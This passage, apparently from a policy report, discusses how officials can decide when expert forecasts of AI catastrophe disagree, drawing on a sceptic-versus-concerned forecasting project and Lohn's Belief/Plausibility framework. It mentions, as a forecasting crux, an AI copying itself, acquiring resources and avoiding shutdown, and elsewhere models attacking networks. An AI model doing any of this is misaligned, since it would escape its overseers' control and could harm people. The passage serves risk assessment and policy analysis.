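Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap between the groups. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about research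 on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

Different long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Those outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being.

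The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The evidence for this explanation is mainly what participants wrote and said, which is harder to measure than their forecasts. But the explanation fits the fact that neither side moved very far in eight weeks of argument.

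The project is a weak test of what discussion can do. It had only 22 participants and no comparison group that made forecasts without talking to the other side. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and found the concerned group partly through staff at the project's funder. Above all, no experiment run during those eight weeks could show what will happen by 2100. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a particular model will attack a network can often find out within days, so discussion may work better for a single release.

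### What a lasting disagreement can tell an official

A disagreement that survives this process suggests that another round of discussion would be a poor use of time, but the cruxes show an official what to watch for. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, and the concerned group said it would be less worried if years passed without any.

The process can also show that the decision doesn't depend on who is right. One of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. If a precaution is worth taking at both ends of the range, the official can take it before the disagreement is resolved.

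None of this makes a lasting disagreement a leading signal. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because trusted colleagues would change their minds in response to surprising new evidence. If so, a sudden shift in a long-standing disagreement may be a better signal than its usual size.

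### Deciding while the spread remains

Suppose five evaluators put a model's chance of an incident at 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30%, and no further test is possible before the decision. An incident would again cost $100 million, and a precaution would halve the chance of one. The precaution is therefore worth $5 million at the average estimate of 10%, $15 million at the highest estimate and $1 million at the lowest. Three rules give different answers:

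| Cost of the precaution | Act on the average | Act on the most worried evaluator | Choose the smaller possible mistake across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| $6 million | Don't | Take it | Take it |
| $10 million | Don't | Take it | Don't |

The rule in the last column compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the official takes a $6 million precaution and the true chance is 2%, the precaution saves only $1 million, so the mistake costs $5 million. If the official skips it and the true chance is 30%, the mistake costs $9 million. Taking the precaution therefore has the smaller worst case. If the precaution costs $10 million instead, wrongly taking it costs $9 million and wrongly skipping it costs $5 million, so skipping it has the smaller worst case.

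**The average** uses everyone's judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. If the evaluators are equally credible and their errors are unrelated, it is hard to justify using anything else. But the average can hide the estimate of the one person who has found a real flaw, and it is too low if worried evaluators have stayed silent. It also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging these five estimates in log-odds gives 6.7% instead of 10%, which makes the precaution worth about $3.3 million, so it is no longer worth taking at a cost of $4 million.

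**The most worried credible evaluator** is a better guide when one person has had more access than the rest, or when several developers could each release a similar model and the most optimistic one will act first. But the highest estimate rises with the size of the panel. If evaluators are right on average and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five estimates will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty about 1.9. The rule also rewards exaggeration and lets one person block a safe model. An official can limit these problems by defining "credible" in advance, for example by requiring a good record on similar questions and a specific reason that a colleague can check.

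**The range** avoids false precision and suits temporary measures such as limited access, which a developer can lift once more evidence arrives. But the developer also needs a rule for turning the range into a decision. The rule in the table amounts to acting on the midpoint, 16%, which depends only on the highest and lowest of the five estimates.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes another way to express a range. Suppose a six-sided die has three sides hidden, and the three visible sides are one star and two blanks. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side in six definitely has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two sides definitely have no star, so Plausibility is 4/6. The difference,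 3/6, is ignorance about the hidden sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

The same probability can therefore come from different states of knowledge. In Lohn's system, an evaluator who says 25% may have 0.25 units of evidence for a catastrophe, 0.75 against it and no ignorance. Another may have 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Paying for more tests makes much more sense in the second case, because the second evaluator knows almost nothing while the first has little left to learn. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project could in principle have had equal Belief in catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it, but acknowledges that the two groups' arguments suggest otherwise.

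The method becomes less convincing when it combines the judgments of several experts. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, one standard formula (Yager's rule) gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, while another (Dempster's rule) gives 0.042 for both. The same two estimates can produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. Both formulas also assume that the experts are independent, but AI evaluators who rely on the same tests are not. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

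An official shouldn't act on Plausibility alone either. It is close to 1 for any danger that nobody understands well, so a rule based on it would stop almost every new kind of model.

Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formulas, is that officials should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against it. If the evaluator who estimates 30% has seen the model attack a simulated network, and the one who estimates 2% has merely seen no sign of trouble, the official has good reason to give the first estimate more weight than an average would. If the 30% is a guess and the 2% comes from months of testing, the average is probably too high.

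Whichever rule officials prefer, they should choose it before they see the estimates. At a cost of $6 million, these five estimates can support either decision depending on the rule, so anyone who chooses the rule afterwards can use it to get the decision they want.
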